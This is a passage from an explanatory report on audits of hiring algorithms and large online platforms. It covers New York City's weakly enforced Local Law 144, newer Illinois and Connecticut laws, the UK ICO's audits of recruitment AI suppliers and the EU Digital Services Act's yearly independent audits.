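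These are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that more than half of the 32 broke the law. But the 32 were an unusually favourable group, because the DCWP had taken them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, which left out employers that had posted nothing.

The DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement with the city's technology office for expert help, but it didn't use either when judging possible violations. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law.

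The DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, so those complaints never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

The DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Limited resources are a fair defense, but the lack of evidence is a much weaker one, because applicants often can't tell that software rejected them, and anyone who did complain would probably have reached the wrong office.

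The DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some.

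### What has changed since the state's review?

Sam Levine became commissioner of the DCWP in January 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

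Levine's best-known cases have been about delivery workers' pay, hidden hotel fees and employment agencies that charged job-seekers illegal fees. One employment agency faced a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties. Gibson Dunn's April review, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes these cases but none brought under Local Law 144. The department has clearly become more willing to sue, but a missing bias audit is harder to spot than an illegal fee, because the person it affects isn't charged anything.

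New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that newer state laws have taken a different approach. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use it. The state has postponed the detailed rules on those notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's framework but requires written notices instead of bias audits. When someone sues for discrimination, courts there may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

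New York requires employers to measure a gap but doesn't limit how large it can be. Illinois prohibits a discriminatory effect, but nobody is required to measure it. Connecticut gives employers a reason to test, because good evidence could help them in court, but applicants may never see the results unless there is a case.

### What UK inspectors found at recruitment AI companies

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined companies that develop or supply tools for finding, screening or selecting job candidates. Its staff read policies, interviewed employees and studied design documents. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) doesn't name them.

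The auditors made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part. The report's summary says they accepted all of them, but the announcement by the ICO (2024) is more exact: "accepted or partially accepted". The companies scored the audits between 9.0 and 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding and helping them to reduce risks. This is encouraging, but companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing to improve than those that don't.

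The worst faults were ones that a New York bias audit would probably miss:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
- Some suppliers copied information from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media to build databases of potential candidates, who rarely knew about it.
- One company said it kept profiles for a year, but restarted the clock whenever it updated them, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.
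- Several suppliers wrongly described themselves as processors, which have fewer duties under data protection law, when they were controllers.
- One had launched its tool without a formal accuracy test and relied on its being "at least better than random". It gave only indicative grades that recruiters could correct, and the ICO wrote that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions without human intervention.

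The audits also found that several suppliers tested for bias using guesses about candidates' gender and ethnicity, often based on their names. The ICO objected that the guesses weren't accurate enough and that suppliers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge.

Wrong guesses can also make a biased tool look fair. In the earlier example, the tool selects 40% of the 100 applicants in group A and 30% of the 100 in group B. If the supplier mistakenly assigns 20% of each group to the other, the people labelled "A" include 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and the tool selects 38 of them. It selects 32 of those labelled "B". With no change to the tool, the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule.

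The ICO went back to some companies with serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations, but not that they had finished. Its audits also excluded generative AI and tools that analyse biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews. In June 2025 the ICO made automated recruitment a priority in its AI and biometrics strategy and promised further scrutiny that would extend to employers.

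### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most demanding audit duty of the three regimes. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. At least once a year, each must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the Act, including its duties to assess risks, handle illegal content and be open about advertising.

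The platform has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running. It gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it can't examine something or reach an opinion, it must explain why. If the opinion isn't "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The platform must later publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

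Recommender systems, which decide what users see in a feed, can be hard to audit. A platform must state in its terms, in plain language, the "main parameters" its recommender uses and why some matter more than others. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can easily check whether that option exists and, with access to the software, whether it works. But a feed may depend on thousands of signals, and the Act doesn't say how many are "main", so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same explanation is complete.

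A favourable audit opinion doesn't bind the Commission, which can investigate for itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading users with its blue "verified" tick, running an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data. X has challenged the decision in court. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, almost a year before platforms published their first audit reports, so it evidently didn't need an audit to find the problems. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommender, which TikTok disputes. A clear description of the recommender wouldn't settle that case, because the question is whether TikTok dealt properly with a risk.

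An AI chatbot can come under the Act as part of a platform that the Commission has already designated, or because its own service is designated. Grok is covered as part of X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. Passing the threshold doesn't automatically start the audit duty. A service's main duties apply four months after it is designated, and the first audit can take up to another year, so a chatbot designated during 2026 wouldn't have to produce an audit until 2027.

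### Why have the results been so weak?

In New York, much of the trouble begins because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city narrowed the law's scope while drafting it, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The research institute Data & Society then objected, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that the proposed rules defined the covered tools too narrowly. Employers need some room for judgement, because a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience shouldn't necessarily require an audit. But the city could have made each employer record the reasons for its decision and show them to the department on request.

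Nobody settled who counts as a qualified auditor either. While the rules were being drafted, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, wrote to the city asking it to set standards for auditors (DCWP, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people working with the new regime, found wide disagreement about what makes an auditor legitimate. Auditors also struggled to get data from the companies. The law had left auditors, software suppliers and employers to work out what compliance meant, and all three had reasons to prefer a cheap form of it.

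Employers in New York and platforms in the EU choose and pay their auditors. This creates the same conflict of interest as in assessments at frontier developers, but here rules partly limit it. New York bars auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. The EU goes further by limiting the other services auditors can provide to a platform and repeated audits by the same auditor. Neither regime stops a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and where standards are vague, a lenient auditor may not be doing anything wrong.

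Weak enforcement probably did the most damage in New York, because it made the law's other faults less risky to exploit. An employer that suspected it needed an audit could weigh the certain cost of commissioning one against a penalty that the city almost never imposed. California's SB 53 also lacks regular official checks. The ICO's experience suggests that an expert regulator can find a great deal in a few months by reading documents and talking to staff, even without a new audit law. But the companies it examined had agreed to take part.

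### Do poor early audits lead to better ones?

The best defence of these laws is that a city that waited for an agreed method of auditing hiring algorithms might have waited a long time. None existed in 2021, and companies had little reason to pay for audits that nobody required. New York's rules created paid work for auditors and made results public, so researchers could find the missing data, the unsuitable measures and the gaps in the definition. The Comptroller could compare two reviews of the same companies only because those companies had published something to review.

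Financial auditing also developed through practice and repeated failure, and its standards are much stricter now than in the nineteenth century. The EU's law seems to reflect some of the same lessons. It sets rules on auditors' independence, requires an explanation when an auditor gives no opinion, and has a regulator that makes its own findings.

The defence depends on someone using what the early audits reveal. The DCWP has promised better reviews, but it refused to look for employers that publish nothing, even though they are the clearest problem in the early evidence. Connecticut's legislators borrowed from New York's framework but left out the audit requirement. Weak audits can also do harm in the meantime if applicants or courts take a published ratio of 0.84 as proof that a tool is fair, even though the supplier guessed everyone's ethnicity from their names.
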